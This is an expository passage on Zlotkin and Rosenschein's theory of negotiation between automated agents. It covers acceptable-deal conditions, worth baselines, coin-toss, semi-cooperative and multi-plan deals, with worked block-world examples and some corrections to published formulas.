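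The contrast is sharpest when one agent has much less work than the other. If their stand-alone costs are 10 and 2 and the combined cost is 10, the second agent does everything with probability 0.1. It expects to save 1, but one time in ten it bears a cost of 10 instead of 2. A cautious owner might refuse such a deal, so it relies heavily on the assumptions that agents maximise expected utility and that their commitments are binding.

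Lotteries over a fixed division can be less extreme. In the school run, if the parents toss a coin for the whole job, one drives for 30 minutes and the other stays at home. If they toss it for the two parts of the division, one drives for 20 minutes and the other for 10. Each parent drives for 15 minutes on average either way, but when the job is divided, the loser does no worse than she would have alone. In Zhang's encounter, the agents could let agent 1 do X and agent 2 do Y and Z with probability 5/6, and swap otherwise. Each would still save 0.5 on average, but agent 1's cost would be either 1 or 4 instead of 0 or 5.

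The model treats such deals as equivalent because their expected utilities are the same. A designer who wants to limit the effect of bad luck could add a rule for choosing among them. An agent's two possible costs differ by the gap between the roles, so the rule should pick the division with the smallest gap that still allows an equal split. If that gap equals the difference between the stand-alone costs, the agents need no lottery. The postmen have no such option, because every way of dividing the six addresses between them costs more than 7 in total.

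The agents can also avoid the lottery by negotiating over a longer period. Suppose the same letters arrive on 14 days, and the agents treat all 14 rounds as one encounter. Agent 1 can do nine of the rounds and agent 2 five. Agent 1 then walks 63 instead of 84, and agent 2 walks 35 instead of 56, so each actually saves 21. This is consistent with the assumption of isolated negotiation, provided that the agents agree on the whole period at once and don't make today's deal depend on promises about later talks.

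The utility formula leaves out any time saved by dividing the work. In the 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that two postmen working at once may finish sooner than one doing everything. This makes no difference to the negotiation set if each can go home after finishing its own part. But if both have to wait at the post office until every letter has been delivered, waiting time becomes a cost. In the example with a combined round of 7, the all-or-nothing deal would keep both agents busy or waiting for 7 units of time, whichever of them did the walking. That is longer than either agent's own round, so the deal saves neither of them anything if their owners count waiting time the same as walking time.

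## Testing for an acceptable deal and changing the baseline when there is none

The six-step calculation assumes that at least one deal remains after step 5, which is always true in a TOD. The conflict deal gives both agents a utility of 0, so there is at least one individually rational deal. No deal can dominate an individually rational deal with the largest sum of utilities, because the dominating deal would also be individually rational and would have a larger sum. A deal with the largest sum is therefore in the negotiation set. A largest sum exists because there are only finitely many ways to divide the tasks, and the odds of a lottery don't affect the total.

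An SOD has no conflict deal to start the argument from. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list three reasons the agents may fail to find a plan they both accept: no state satisfies both goals, the available operations cannot reach such a state, or reaching it has a cost that one of the agents refuses to accept. A designer can find the first two problems by looking at the goals and the operations, but finding the third requires comparing costs.

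### The sum and min conditions

Let a and b be the stand-alone costs of agents 1 and 2. Take a joint plan that achieves both goals, and let r be the cost of its cheaper role and R the cost of its dearer one. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that the negotiation set is non-empty if and only if some such plan meets two conditions:

- the sum condition: r + R ≤ a + b
- the min condition: r ≤ the smaller of a and b.

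Both conditions are necessary. In any individually rational deal based on this plan, the agents' expected costs add up to r + R, and neither agent's expected cost exceeds its stand-alone cost, so r + R cannot exceed a + b. Each agent's expected cost is also a weighted average of r and R, so it is at least r. Under any lottery, an agent with a stand-alone cost below r would therefore do worse than it would alone.

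For the other direction, suppose a plan meets both conditions, and number the agents so that a ≤ b. If R ≤ b, the agents need no lottery, because agent 1 can take the lower-cost role and agent 2 the higher-cost one, and neither has a higher cost than it would alone.

If R > b, then a is also below R, and the min condition puts it at or above r. A lottery can therefore make agent 1's expected cost exactly a. The probability that agent 1 takes the cheaper role has to be

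p = (R − a) / (R − r).

Agent 2 takes on the rest of the total, r + R − a, which is at most b because of the sum condition.

If the deal is built as above from a plan with the lowest total cost among those that meet both conditions, it is also Pareto optimal. Any deal that dominated it would be individually rational, so that deal's plan would also meet both conditions. That plan would have a lower total cost, which contradicts the choice of the lowest-cost plan.

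Suppose agents 1 and 2 have stand-alone costs of 4 and 5, and the roles cost 2 and 6. The roles cost 8 in total, less than the stand-alone total of 9, and the cheaper role costs less than 4. The formula gives p = 1/2, so each agent has an expected cost of 4. Agent 1 gains nothing at these odds, but they are enough to prove that a deal exists. A product-maximising mechanism would choose a different probability, giving expected costs of 3.5 and 4.5 and a utility of 0.5 each.

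Neither the sum condition nor the min condition is enough alone. If the stand-alone costs are 10 and 1 and both roles cost 5, the plan meets the sum condition, because 10 is less than 11. But the second agent's cost would rise from 1 to 5, and a lottery over the roles can't change that because they cost the same. If the stand-alone costs are 4 and 4 and the roles cost 2 and 8, the plan meets the min condition. But the expected costs add up to 10, so at least one agent has an expected cost of 5 or more, which exceeds its stand-alone cost of 4.

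The same plan has to meet both conditions. Suppose agent 1's stand-alone cost is 10, agent 2's is 2, and only two plans are available. Plan X has two roles costing 5 each, so it passes the sum condition but fails the min condition. Plan Y has roles costing 13 and 0, so it passes the min condition but fails the sum condition. The basic model has no acceptable deal here, because its lotteries only assign the roles within a single plan. If the agents could also draw lots between plans, they could choose Plan Y with probability 0.6 and have agent 1 take its larger role. Agent 1's expected cost would then be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 13 = 9.8, and agent 2's would be 2. The negotiation set can therefore be empty because of the type of deal the protocol allows, as well as because of the costs.

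The proof also assumes that the agents can swap roles and still achieve both goals. If the stand-alone costs are 6 and 6 and the roles cost 8 and 3, assigning the roles by a fair coin gives each agent an expected cost of 5.5. But the couple with one car can't swap roles, because each spouse would end up at the other's office. When roles can't be swapped, the designer has to compare the cost of each agent's role with that agent's stand-alone cost, and the agent whose role costs 8 would refuse the deal.

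### Two encounters with blocks

In the first encounter, described earlier, the white block in slot 1 and the black block in slot 2 must swap places. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Each agent's cost is 4 if it works alone and 2 if they work together.

The second encounter adds two gray blocks, stacked in slot 3. Agent 1 now wants the white block in slot 2 and agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, in both cases not directly on the table. Either agent could achieve its goal alone at a cost of 2, by putting its block on top of the other agent's. The two plans are incompatible because each relies on the other agent's block staying where it is.

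The goals themselves are compatible if the gray blocks serve as bases:

1. One agent lifts the white block and holds it.
2. The other moves a gray block to slot 1, puts the black block on top of it, and moves the second gray block to slot 2.
3. The first agent puts the white block down on the gray block in slot 2.

The first agent performs two operations and the second performs six. Neither the white nor the black block can end up at the bottom of slot 1 or slot 2, so both gray blocks have to go there. All four blocks must therefore move, and no plan takes fewer than eight operations in total. The agents can't split these evenly, because whoever lifts the first coloured block has to hold it until the other three are in place.

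| | First encounter | Second encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone costs | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Role costs | 2, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Sum condition | 4 ≤ 8, passes | 8 > 4, fails |
| Min condition | 2 ≤ 4, passes | 2 ≤ 2, passes |
| Result | each agent saves 2 | no acceptable deal |

With a fair coin, each agent in the second encounter would have an expected cost of 4, twice its stand-alone cost. If the stand-alone cost is the baseline, each agent's utility is −2, so both reject the only plan that would achieve both their goals.

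### What happens when talks fail

Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that if the agents fail to agree, the world stays in its initial state. In the second encounter, both coloured blocks would then stay on the table and neither agent would achieve its goal. An agent willing to achieve its goal at a cost of 4 has rejected a deal with that cost because it could have achieved the goal at a cost of 2 in a world without the other agent, an option it doesn't have.

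A postman who refuses a deal can pick up his own letters and deliver them at his stand-alone cost, whatever the other postman does. His baseline is therefore a real fallback, whereas stand-alone cost in an SOD is only a hypothetical one.

Something must enforce the assumption that nothing happens after talks fail, because an agent could otherwise carry out its own plan. The table shows agent 2's cost of achieving its goal if agent 1 achieved its own first. It includes the school run for comparison, and the third row is the earlier two-slot encounter, in which the white block starts on top of the black one in slot 1. Agent 1 wants their order reversed in either slot, while agent 2 wants both blocks in slot 1, where they already are.

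| Encounter | Agent 2's stand-alone cost | Its cost after agent 1 has acted |
|---|---|---|
| First blocks encounter | 4 | 2 |
| Second blocks encounter | 2 | 4 |
| Stack in two slots | 0 | 4 |
| School run | 20 | 20 |

In the first blocks encounter, agent 1 has to move the black block to slot 3 to make room for the white one. Agent 1 also vacates slot 1, so agent 2 can finish with a single move. Agent 2's cost would then be 2, the same as under the deal, so it loses nothing by refusing to negotiate if it expects agent 1 to act. Agent 1 can reason the same way, so each may wait for the other to go first.

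In the second encounter, the agents have an incentive to race instead. If agent 1 puts the white block on the black one, agent 2 can move the white block back to slot 1 and put the black block on top of it, at a cost of 4. That achieves agent 2's goal and undoes agent 1's. Agent 1 can then reverse the pair for another 4, and neither agent has a stopping point the other would accept.

Agent 1 can make a threat in the two-slot stack example, because its own plan moves the stack to slot 2 and agent 2 would incur a cost of 4 to move it back. Agent 1 can therefore propose that they reverse the stack together in slot 1, at a cost of 2 each, and say that it will otherwise proceed alone. The proposal fails the min condition because agent 2's stand-alone cost is 0, but agent 2 would still do better to accept a cost of 2 than to incur 4 afterwards. The threat is believable if agent 1 would rather incur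 a cost of 4 than give up its goal, because it only has to do what it would have done anyway.

Weinberger and Rosenschein's paper on passive threats adds this kind of leverage to the SOD model. An agent's expected outcome without a deal then depends on the other agent's plans, which stand-alone cost excludes by definition. A designer whose agents can act after failed talks should work out that outcome before choosing a baseline. The rest of this section still assumes that failed talks leave the world unchanged.

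### Worth as the baseline

In their 1990 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein redefined utility so that agents could reach agreement in more encounters. The SOD paper develops this with the idea of worth. An agent's worth, wᵢ, is the highest expected cost it would accept to achieve its goal, and its utility becomes

wᵢ − its expected cost in the deal.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the extra cost of dealing with other agents a "coordination overhead" that an agent may have good reason to accept. Suppose two agents each need a communication line for one unit of time, and only one can use it at once. Either would have a cost of 0 alone, but together one has to wait, at a cost of 1. On the original baseline, neither would agree to wait, so the line would stand idle. If the baseline is instead what using the line is worth to each agent, say 3, they can toss a fair coin for the first turn. Each then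 has an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected utility of 2.5.

Using worth as the baseline also fits the assumption about what happens when negotiation fails. An agent that doesn't achieve its goal and does no work has a utility of 0, so zero utility corresponds to an outcome that would actually happen, as it does with stand-alone cost in a TOD.

The two conditions still apply when worth replaces stand-alone cost, because the proof uses a and b only as the highest cost each agent will accept. Some joint plan must now have a total cost of at most w₁ + w₂ and a lowest-cost role that costs no more than the smaller worth.

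In the second blocks encounter, suppose agent 1's goal is worth 3 to it and agent 2's is worth 6. The plan's roles cost 2 and 6. The plan passes both conditions because the total cost of 8 is less than the total worth of 9, and the lower cost of 2 is less than the lower worth of 3. The agents have 1 unit of utility to share. Agent 1 accepts any lottery that gives it the role costing 2 with probability at least 3/4, and agent 2 accepts even a deal in which agent 1 always takes that role.

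| Probability that agent 1 takes the cheaper role | Expected costs | Utilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3, 5 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 2.5, 5.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 1, 0 | 0 |

The product-maximising mechanism picks 7/8. Agent 2 expects to do more than twice as much work as agent 1, even though their goals are mirror images and would take the same amount of work to achieve alone. The agents differ only in that agent 2 was willing to do more work for its goal.

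The size of this effect follows from the equal split. Let T be the plan's total cost. The agents share w₁ + w₂ − T, and each gets half, so agent 1's expected cost is

w₁ − (w₁ + w₂ − T)/2 = (T + w₁ − w₂)/2.

Each extra unit of worth raises an agent's own expected cost by half a unit and lowers the other agent's by the same amount, until one agent always has the higher-cost role. With worths of 3 and 10, for example, agent 1 always has a cost of 2 and agent 2 a cost of 6, and the lottery can't shift any more of the cost to agent 2. An agent may therefore gain by understating its worth, which a later section examines.

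Worth is also useful when an agent can't achieve its goal alone. Suppose a world has only two slots, and both agents want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 1 and leave it there. Neither can do this alone, so their stand-alone costs are infinite. Every deal with finite costs then has infinite utility, so the agents can't compare these deals. The reversal costs each agent 2, so if it is worth 5 to each, each has a utility of 3.

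Changing the baseline creates deals when worth is above stand-alone cost, but it may not when an agent values its goal at less than that cost. In the first blocks encounter, agents with worths of 3 would not work alone at a cost of 4, but they would work together at a cost of 2 each. Agents with worths of 1 would refuse even that, although their stand-alone costs satisfy both conditions.

Worth is the wrong baseline in two situations. The first is when the initial state already satisfies an agent's goal. In the two-slot stack encounter, suppose both goals are worth 10. Reversing the stack costs 2 per agent, so both agents appear to gain 8. But agent 2 would refuse if failed talks leave the blocks where they are, because it already has what it wants at no cost. A designer should check whether the initial state satisfies any agent's goal before applying the conditions.

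The other case arises when an agent has a real fallback, as in any TOD. Suppose two postmen have stand-alone costs of 10 and 2, a combined cost of 10, and worths of 12 each. Maximising the product of their utilities, measured from worth, would give each an expected cost of 5. The second postman would refuse, because he can deliver his own letters for 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid this by treating an agent's stand-alone cost in a TOD as its worth. An agent that can always do its job alone has no reason to accept a deal that costs it more, however much it values having the job done.

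### Four kinds of encounter

With two baselines available, Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish four kinds of encounter by asking whether each agent is glad that the other exists.

- Cooperative: there is a deal in the negotiation set that both agents prefer to achieving their goals alone.
- Compromise: there are deals that both agents accept, but each would rather be alone in the world.
- Mixed: one agent welcomes the other's presence, and the other would rather be alone.
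- Conflict: the negotiation set is empty.

All four kinds of encounter can occur in an SOD, but only the cooperative kind occurs in a TOD. The word "prefer" has to include ties, because some TOD encounters offer no saving, such as when two fax senders have no locations in common. A mixed encounter, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein call "non-symmetric cooperative/compromise", is unrelated to mixed deals.

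The first blocks encounter is cooperative if each goal is worth at least 2 to its agent. The second is a compromise if the goals are worth, say, 4 and 5. For a mixed encounter, suppose the stand-alone costs are 8 and 2, the goals are worth 8 and 6, and the only joint plan has roles costing 5 and 4. Agent 1 takes the role costing 5 and saves 3 compared with working alone. Agent 2 takes the role costing 4, which is twice its stand-alone cost but less than the 6 its goal is worth to it.

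Conflict can arise because costs are too high or because the goals are incompatible. In the second blocks encounter, worths of 3 and 4 are too small to cover a total cost of 8. Worths of 1 and 10 cover the total, but even the role with the lower cost exceeds the first agent's worth. Higher worths would solve both problems, but they would not help if agent 1 wanted the white block on top of the black one in slot 2 and agent 2 wanted the black block on top of the white one in slot 1. No state satisfies both of those goals, so the agents need a different type of deal, which may achieve only one goal.

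When the negotiation set is not empty, the SOD paper gives a test for each agent:

1. If the agent's worth is no greater than its stand-alone cost, it is in a cooperative situation. Any deal it accepts costs no more than working alone.
2. Otherwise, lower its worth to its stand-alone cost, leave the other agent's worth unchanged, and check again for an acceptable deal. If there is none, the agent is in a compromise situation. If there is one, its situation is cooperative.

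This test does not always match the definitions when applied to the second blocks encounter. The table shows its results for several pairs of worths, where both stand-alone costs are 2 and the roles cost 2 and 6.

| Worths | Expected costs | Result for agent 1 | Result for agent 2 | Who pays more than alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 3.5, 4.5 | compromise | compromise | both |
| 3, 6 | 2.5, 5.5 | cooperative | compromise | both |
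| 6, 6 | 4, 4 | cooperative | cooperative | both |
| 3, 10 | 2, 6 | cooperative | compromise | agent 2 |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the encounter with worths of 3 and 6 as their example of a compromise, but it is mixed by their own test. Lowering agent 1's worth from 3 to 2 still leaves one acceptable deal, in which agent 2 always takes the role that costs 6. Agent 1's situation therefore counts as cooperative, although its cost is 2.5 under the deal the mechanism picks.

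Worths of 6 and 6 produce a larger discrepancy. Each agent passes the test for cooperation, because each could bear a cost of only 2 if the other bore 6, but they can't both do so in the same deal. The definition of a cooperative encounter requires a single deal that both agents like at least as much as being alone. No such deal exists here, because the total cost is 8 and the stand-alone costs add up to 4.

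A designer can avoid this problem by testing both agents together. The designer first checks the two conditions using the worths. If no plan passes, the encounter is a conflict. Otherwise, the designer replaces each worth that is higher than the agent's stand-alone cost with that cost and checks again. If a plan passes this time, the encounter is cooperative. If none does, every deal gives at least one agent a higher cost than it would have alone, and the designer can compare each agent's expected cost in the chosen deal with its stand-alone cost. The encounter is a compromise if both agents' costs are higher in the deal, and mixed if only one agent's is. By this procedure, the first three rows of the table are compromises and the last is mixed.

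### Agents that would pay any price

Some agents would accept any cost to achieve their goal, and others cannot assign a numerical worth to their goal. Both kinds can still rank deals, since they prefer lower costs. But the product of utilities requires finite numbers, and an infinite worth minus any finite cost is still infinite.

For encounters where both agents have unlimited worth and know this about each other, Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose a baseline they describe as "cleaning up after yourself". To remove the burden its presence places on the other agent, a tidy agent offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent's part costs less than that agent's stand-alone cost. They define this formally in a separate 1993 paper, *The extent of cooperation in state-oriented domains*, and prove there that two tidy agents always have a non-empty negotiation set if some joint plan achieves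 both agents' goals.

In the second blocks encounter, for example, an agent that takes the role costing 6 leaves the other with a cost of 2, which equals the other's stand-alone cost. It can't leave the other with less without doing all the work itself, so "less than" has to mean "no more than" here. Each agent therefore offers to accept a cost of up to 6. If 6 is the baseline for both and a fair coin decides who takes which role, each has an expected cost of 4 and a utility of 2.

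More generally, if a plan has a total cost of T and its roles allow the necessary lotteries, agent 1 offers to pay T − b and agent 2 offers to pay T − a. Together the offers exceed the total cost by

(T − b) + (T − a) − T = T − a − b,

which is the coordination overhead. An equal split of this amount gives agent 1 an expected cost of

(T − b) − (T − a − b)/2 = a + (T − a − b)/2.

Each agent thus bears its stand-alone cost plus half the overhead. In the blocks encounter, the overhead is 8 − 2 − 2 = 4, so each agent bears 2 + 2 = 4. Unlike with the worth baseline, an agent doesn't bear more of the cost for valuing its goal more.

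Zlotkin and Rosenschein count stability among the merits of this baseline, but it is stable only if the protocol applies it to both agents. Suppose each designer could choose a baseline, and that agent 1 is tidy while agent 2 refuses any deal that would raise its cost above the stand-alone level. Their limits are 6 and 2, which add up to exactly 8, so there is one acceptable deal. Agent 1 always takes the role with the higher cost, and agent 2's cost is only 2. A designer who expected to meet tidy agents would therefore do better to build an untidy one, but two untidy agents would have no deal. Companies that want tidy agents should make tidiness part of the standard they agree on.

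The verbal definition also doesn't settle some cases. Suppose the stand-alone costs are 10 and 1, and the only joint plan has two roles that cost 5 each. No offer from the first agent can bring the second agent's cost below 5. Two agents with unlimited worth would still carry out the plan, because each would rather bear a cost of 5 than give up its goal. They have nothing to bargain over, since every lottery gives each of them a cost of 5.

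## Valuing deals when both goals cannot be achieved

Changing the baseline can't help agents with contradictory goals. For example, agent 1 wants the white block on top of the black one in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block on top of the white one in slot 1. Either could achieve its goal alone by moving one block, at a cost of 2, so they can still make a deal about whose goal to achieve.

### Tossing a coin

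The simplest deal that Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose is a weighted coin toss. Agent 1 wins with probability p, and the winner achieves its own goal alone. The loser does no work and gets nothing, so its utility is 0. Both agents also have a utility of 0 if they can't agree on the odds.

Let w₁ and w₂ be the agents' worths and c₁ and c₂ their stand-alone costs. Their expected utilities are

u₁ = p(w₁ − c₁) and u₂ = (1 − p)(w₂ − c₂).

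The product is p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂). Only p(1 − p) depends on the odds. Its derivative, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/2, and its second derivative is negative, so a fair coin gives the largest product.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that this holds for any worths and costs, but each goal must be worth more to its agent than it costs. If only one agent's goal costs more than it is worth, the product is negative and a fair coin minimizes it. That agent would be worse off if it won the toss and carried out its plan.

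The agents may gain different amounts even though a fair coin gives them equal chances of winning. For example, if the goals in the two-block encounter are worth 12 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, winning gives them utilities of 10 and 2.

| Probability that agent 1 wins | Utilities | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.67, 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.78 |
| 1/2 | 5, 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 10, 0 | 10 | 0 |

The sum is largest when agent 1 always wins, because it has more to gain, but agent 2 then gets nothing. The egalitarian solution requires p = 1/6, so it differs from the product-maximising deal. The two coincide in a subadditive TOD, but here the lottery determines which agent gets a prize, and the prizes differ in size.

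If the agents could make payments, agent 1 could always achieve its goal and compensate agent 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that a product-maximising mechanism would then split the gain equally, giving each agent 5. Agent 1 would expect the same amount from the coin toss, so the whole improvement goes to agent 2. This split assumes that both agents get nothing if they fail to agree on a payment. If they would toss a fair coin instead, they would share only the extra 4 units, and an equal split would leave agent 1 with 7 and agent 2 with 3.

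A coin toss can also resolve a conflict that arises from high costs. In the earlier encounter with two gray blocks, each agent's stand-alone cost is 2, but achieving both goals costs 8. If the goals are worth 3 and 4, their combined worth is less than that cost, but a fair coin gives the agents expected utilities of 0.5 and 1. More generally, the agents have an acceptable deal whenever each goal is worth at least its stand-alone cost.

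The exception is an encounter in which the initial state already satisfies one agent's goal. If that goal is worth 10, the agent's expected utility from a fair coin toss is 5, but it can keep all 10 by letting the negotiation fail.

### Cooperating before the toss

Agents with contradictory goals may still want some of the same things. Suppose agent 1 wants to move a block from slot 2 to slot 3, and agent 2 wants to move it to slot 1. Both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. For a lone agent, moving the single block costs 2 and reversing the stack costs 8, or 10 in total. If each goal is worth 12, immediately tossing a coin to decide whose goal is achieved gives each agent an expected utility of ½(12 − 10) = 1.

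The agents can do better by reversing the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and then tossing a coin to decide where the other block goes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal and write it as (t, J, q). J is a mixed joint plan that moves the world from its initial state to an intermediate state t, where the agents toss the coin. Agent 1 wins the toss with probability q, and the winner then completes its own goal alone.

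To calculate agent i's utility, let Cᵢ be its expected cost in J and rᵢ the cost of getting from t to its goal alone. Let qᵢ be its chance of winning, which is q for agent 1 and 1 − q for agent 2. Its utility is wᵢ − Cᵢ − rᵢ if it wins and −Cᵢ if it loses, so

uᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − Cᵢ − rᵢ) − (1 − qᵢ)Cᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − rᵢ) − Cᵢ.

The agent incurs the cost of the first stage whether it wins or loses, so its chance of winning is multiplied only by the worth of its goal minus the remaining cost.

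In the example, reversing the stack costs each agent 2 and moving the other block costs the winner another 2. Each agent's expected utility is

½(12 − 2) − 2 = 3.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein calculate ½(12 − 2 − 2) = 4, which is half the winner's utility of 8, as if the loser's utility were 0. But the loser also bears a cost of 2 for reversing the stack, so the correct figure is the average of 8 and −2, which is 3. Their other results for the same encounter, 1 at a worth of 8 and 2 at a worth of 10, agree with the formula.

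| Worth of each goal | Toss immediately | Reverse the stack, then toss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |

The semi-cooperative deal is still better than an immediate toss by 2 in every row. After an immediate toss, the winner reverses the stack alone at a cost of 8, so each agent's expected cost is 4. If they reverse it together before the toss, the cost to each is 2. When each goal is worth 8, neither agent would pursue its goal alone, but the semi-cooperative deal still gives both a positive utility.

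A fair coin doesn't always maximise the product once the agents have shared some work. If the costs of the first stage are fixed, setting the derivative of the product to zero gives

q = ½ + ½[C₁/(w₁ − r₁) − C₂/(w₂ − r₂)].

The coin is fair only if the first stage costs both agents the same fraction of what they could win in the second. If the goals in the example were worth 22 and 12, these fractions would be 2/20 for agent 1 and 2/10 for agent 2. Agent 1 would then win with probability 0.45, giving utilities of 7 and 3.5, whose product is 24.5. A fair coin would give utilities of 8 and 3, whose product is 24.

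### Gambling when both goals are achievable

Zlotkin and Rosenschein reported in 1990 that agents may prefer a deal that achieves only one goal even when an acceptable deal would achieve both. Their 1996 example uses 17 slots. The first 15 contain five copies of the encounter with two gray blocks, and the last two each contain a stack that both agents want to reverse. An agent achieves its goal only if it gets everything it wants in all five copies and both stacks.

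A lone agent would pay 2 for each copy and 8 for each stack, for a total of 26. Suppose the goal is also worth 26 to each agent. The agents have two options:

- They can achieve both goals. Each pays 2 for each stack and an average of 4 for each copy, for an expected cost of 24 and a utility of 2.
- They can reverse the two stacks together, at a cost of 4 each, and then toss a fair coin. The winner pays another 10 to achieve its goal, so its utility is 26 − 4 − 10 = 12. The loser's utility is −4, so each agent's expected utility is 4.

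Both agents therefore prefer the gamble, although it guarantees that one of them will fail.

Achieving one goal costs the agents 18 in total, 8 for the stacks and 10 for the winner's other blocks. Achieving both costs 48, so the second goal adds 30 to the total cost but is worth only 26.

| Worth of each goal | Utility if both goals are achieved | Utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | 1 |
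| 26 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 40 | 16 | 11 |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe this as a borderline case that occurs because the worth is low. The table puts the border at 30.

The same comparison applies to the paper's main example of a compromise, a single copy of this encounter in which agent 1's goal is worth 3 and agent 2's is worth 6. The lottery over the joint plan achieves both goals and gives each agent a utility of 0.5. Tossing a fair coin to decide which one goal to achieve would give them 0.5 and 2, so agent 2 would gain and agent 1 would lose nothing. With worths of 4 and 5, the toss would give them 1 and 1.5 instead of 0.5 each, so both would gain. Achieving the second goal adds 6 to the total cost, which is too much when the agents' worths are low.

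When the agents can achieve both goals, the utility formula needs another term, because the winner's final state may also satisfy the loser's goal. If it does, agent i's utility increases by (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ. The published version of this term mistakenly uses the state that agent i reaches when it wins. That state always satisfies agent i's goal, so every loser would appear to receive its full worth. The term should use the state reached when the other agent wins.

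Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that a semi-cooperative deal can improve on every mixed joint plan only if it never achieves both goals. Suppose agent 1's victory would also achieve agent 2's goal, but not vice versa. Agent 2 would rather lose, since it would get its goal without having to carry out the second stage. Both agents would therefore do at least as well by letting agent 1 win every time. That deal always achieves both goals, so the agents could reach the same result with a mixed joint plan.

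### Cooperating after the toss

In a semi-cooperative deal, the agents share only work that could help either of them, but some encounters contain no such work. Suppose slots 2 and 3 each contain a stack of two blocks. Agent 1 wants to reverse the stack in slot 3 and leave slot 2 as it is, while agent 2 wants to reverse the stack in slot 2 and leave slot 3 as it is. Each agent values its goal at 10 and could achieve it alone at a cost of 8. If they toss a coin at the start to decide whose goal to achieve, each has an expected utility of ½(10 − 8) = 1, and no shared first stage would improve on that.

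But two agents can reverse either stack together at a cost of only 2 each. They can toss a coin to choose which stack to reverse. The winner's utility is 10 − 2 = 8 and the loser's is −2, so each agent's expected utility is 3.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a multi-plan deal. It consists of two mixed joint plans, δ₁ and δ₂, and a probability q. The agents carry out δ₁, which achieves agent 1's goal, with probability q, and otherwise carry out δ₂, which achieves agent 2's goal. If j is the other agent,

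uᵢ = qᵢ[wᵢ − Costᵢ(δᵢ)] − (1 − qᵢ)Costᵢ(δⱼ).

The published formula has q where this one has qᵢ, so it is correct for agent 2 only if q means agent 2's own chance of winning.

| Arrangement in the two-stack encounter | Utility of each agent |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin, and the winner works alone | 1 |
| No other agent exists | 2 |
| Toss a coin, and both agents work | 3 |

Each agent is better off than if it were alone in the world, even though their goals contradict each other, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe the encounter as having become cooperative. This result depends on how much the goals are worth. If each goal is worth w, the multi-plan deal gives an agent w/2 − 2, while working alone would give it w − 8, so the deal is better only when w is below 12. At a worth of 20, an agent would get 8 from the deal but 12 alone, because missing its goal half the time would lose it 10 on average,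 while the other agent's help would save it only 6.

In a multi-plan deal, an agent can also do more work in return for a better chance of achieving its goal. In the two-block encounter with worths of 12 and 4, the fair coin gave utilities of 5 and 1. If agent 1 instead does all the work, whoever wins, it gets 10 if it wins and −2 if it loses. When agent 1 wins with probability q, its expected utility is 12q − 2 and agent 2's is 4(1 − q). The product of the two utilities is largest when q is 7/12, giving utilities of 5 and 1.67. Agent 1's extra work compensates agent 2 without a transfer of money.

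### What the loser has to do

The loser's obligations differ between the three kinds of deal. After a simple toss, it only has to leave the winner's result alone, but it can still gain by breaking this obligation. If agent 1 loses the toss in the two-block encounter, agent 2 puts the black block on the white one. Agent 1 could then undo this and achieve its own goal at a cost of 4, for a gain of 8. The agreement therefore has to cover what the agents do after the winner has finished.

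The loser of a semi-cooperative deal also gets nothing for its work, but it has already done that work when it learns that it has lost. In a multi-plan deal, the loser has to start working after it learns that it will get nothing in return, and in the two-stack encounter it would save 2 by refusing. The next table shows what happens if the loser can refuse and the winner then has to reverse its stack alone. Each cell gives the expected utility of agent 1, then agent 2.

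| | Agent 2 would help after losing | Agent 2 would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 would help after losing | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 would refuse | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by refusing, whatever the other would do, but both do worse if both refuse than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without enforcement, the agents would return to the simple toss, which gives each a utility of 1.

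The assumption of binding commitments rules out such refusals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast binding deals with self-enforcing contracts, in which no party gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep. They leave negotiation based on such contracts to future research. Elsewhere in their work, they rely on penalties for breaking public commitments. In the two-stack encounter, the penalty would have to exceed the 2 units that the loser saves by refusing.

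A designer who doubts that the agents will keep their promises can also delay the coin toss. In the semi-cooperative example with worths of 12, each agent does 2 units of work to reverse the shared stack in return for an even chance of gaining 10. Both have a reason to finish that stage while they don't know who will win. If they tossed first, the loser would have no reason to help. Delaying the toss wouldn't work in the two-stack encounter because the agents can't start work until they know which stack to reverse.

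### From pure deals to multi-plan deals

*Cooperation and Conflict Resolution via Negotiation Among Autonomous Agents in Noncooperative Domains* (1991) arranges the kinds of deal in a hierarchy, from pure to mixed to semi-cooperative to multi-plan, in which each kind includes the ones before it. A semi-cooperative deal becomes a mixed deal if the intermediate state already satisfies both goals. A multi-plan deal can reproduce a semi-cooperative deal if both plans begin with the same shared work and the winner then finishes alone.

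Rewriting a semi-cooperative deal in this way preserves expected utilities but may change when the coin is tossed. If the agents assign roles in the shared work by lottery, the multi-plan deal may also need different odds to give them the same expected costs.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call any product-maximising mechanism based on semi-cooperative deals a Unified Negotiation Protocol, and add that such protocols can also be based on multi-plan deals. Designers can use one protocol for every encounter, without first finding out whether the agents' goals conflict. *Compromise in negotiation* also uses multi-plan deals for goals that agents can partly achieve.

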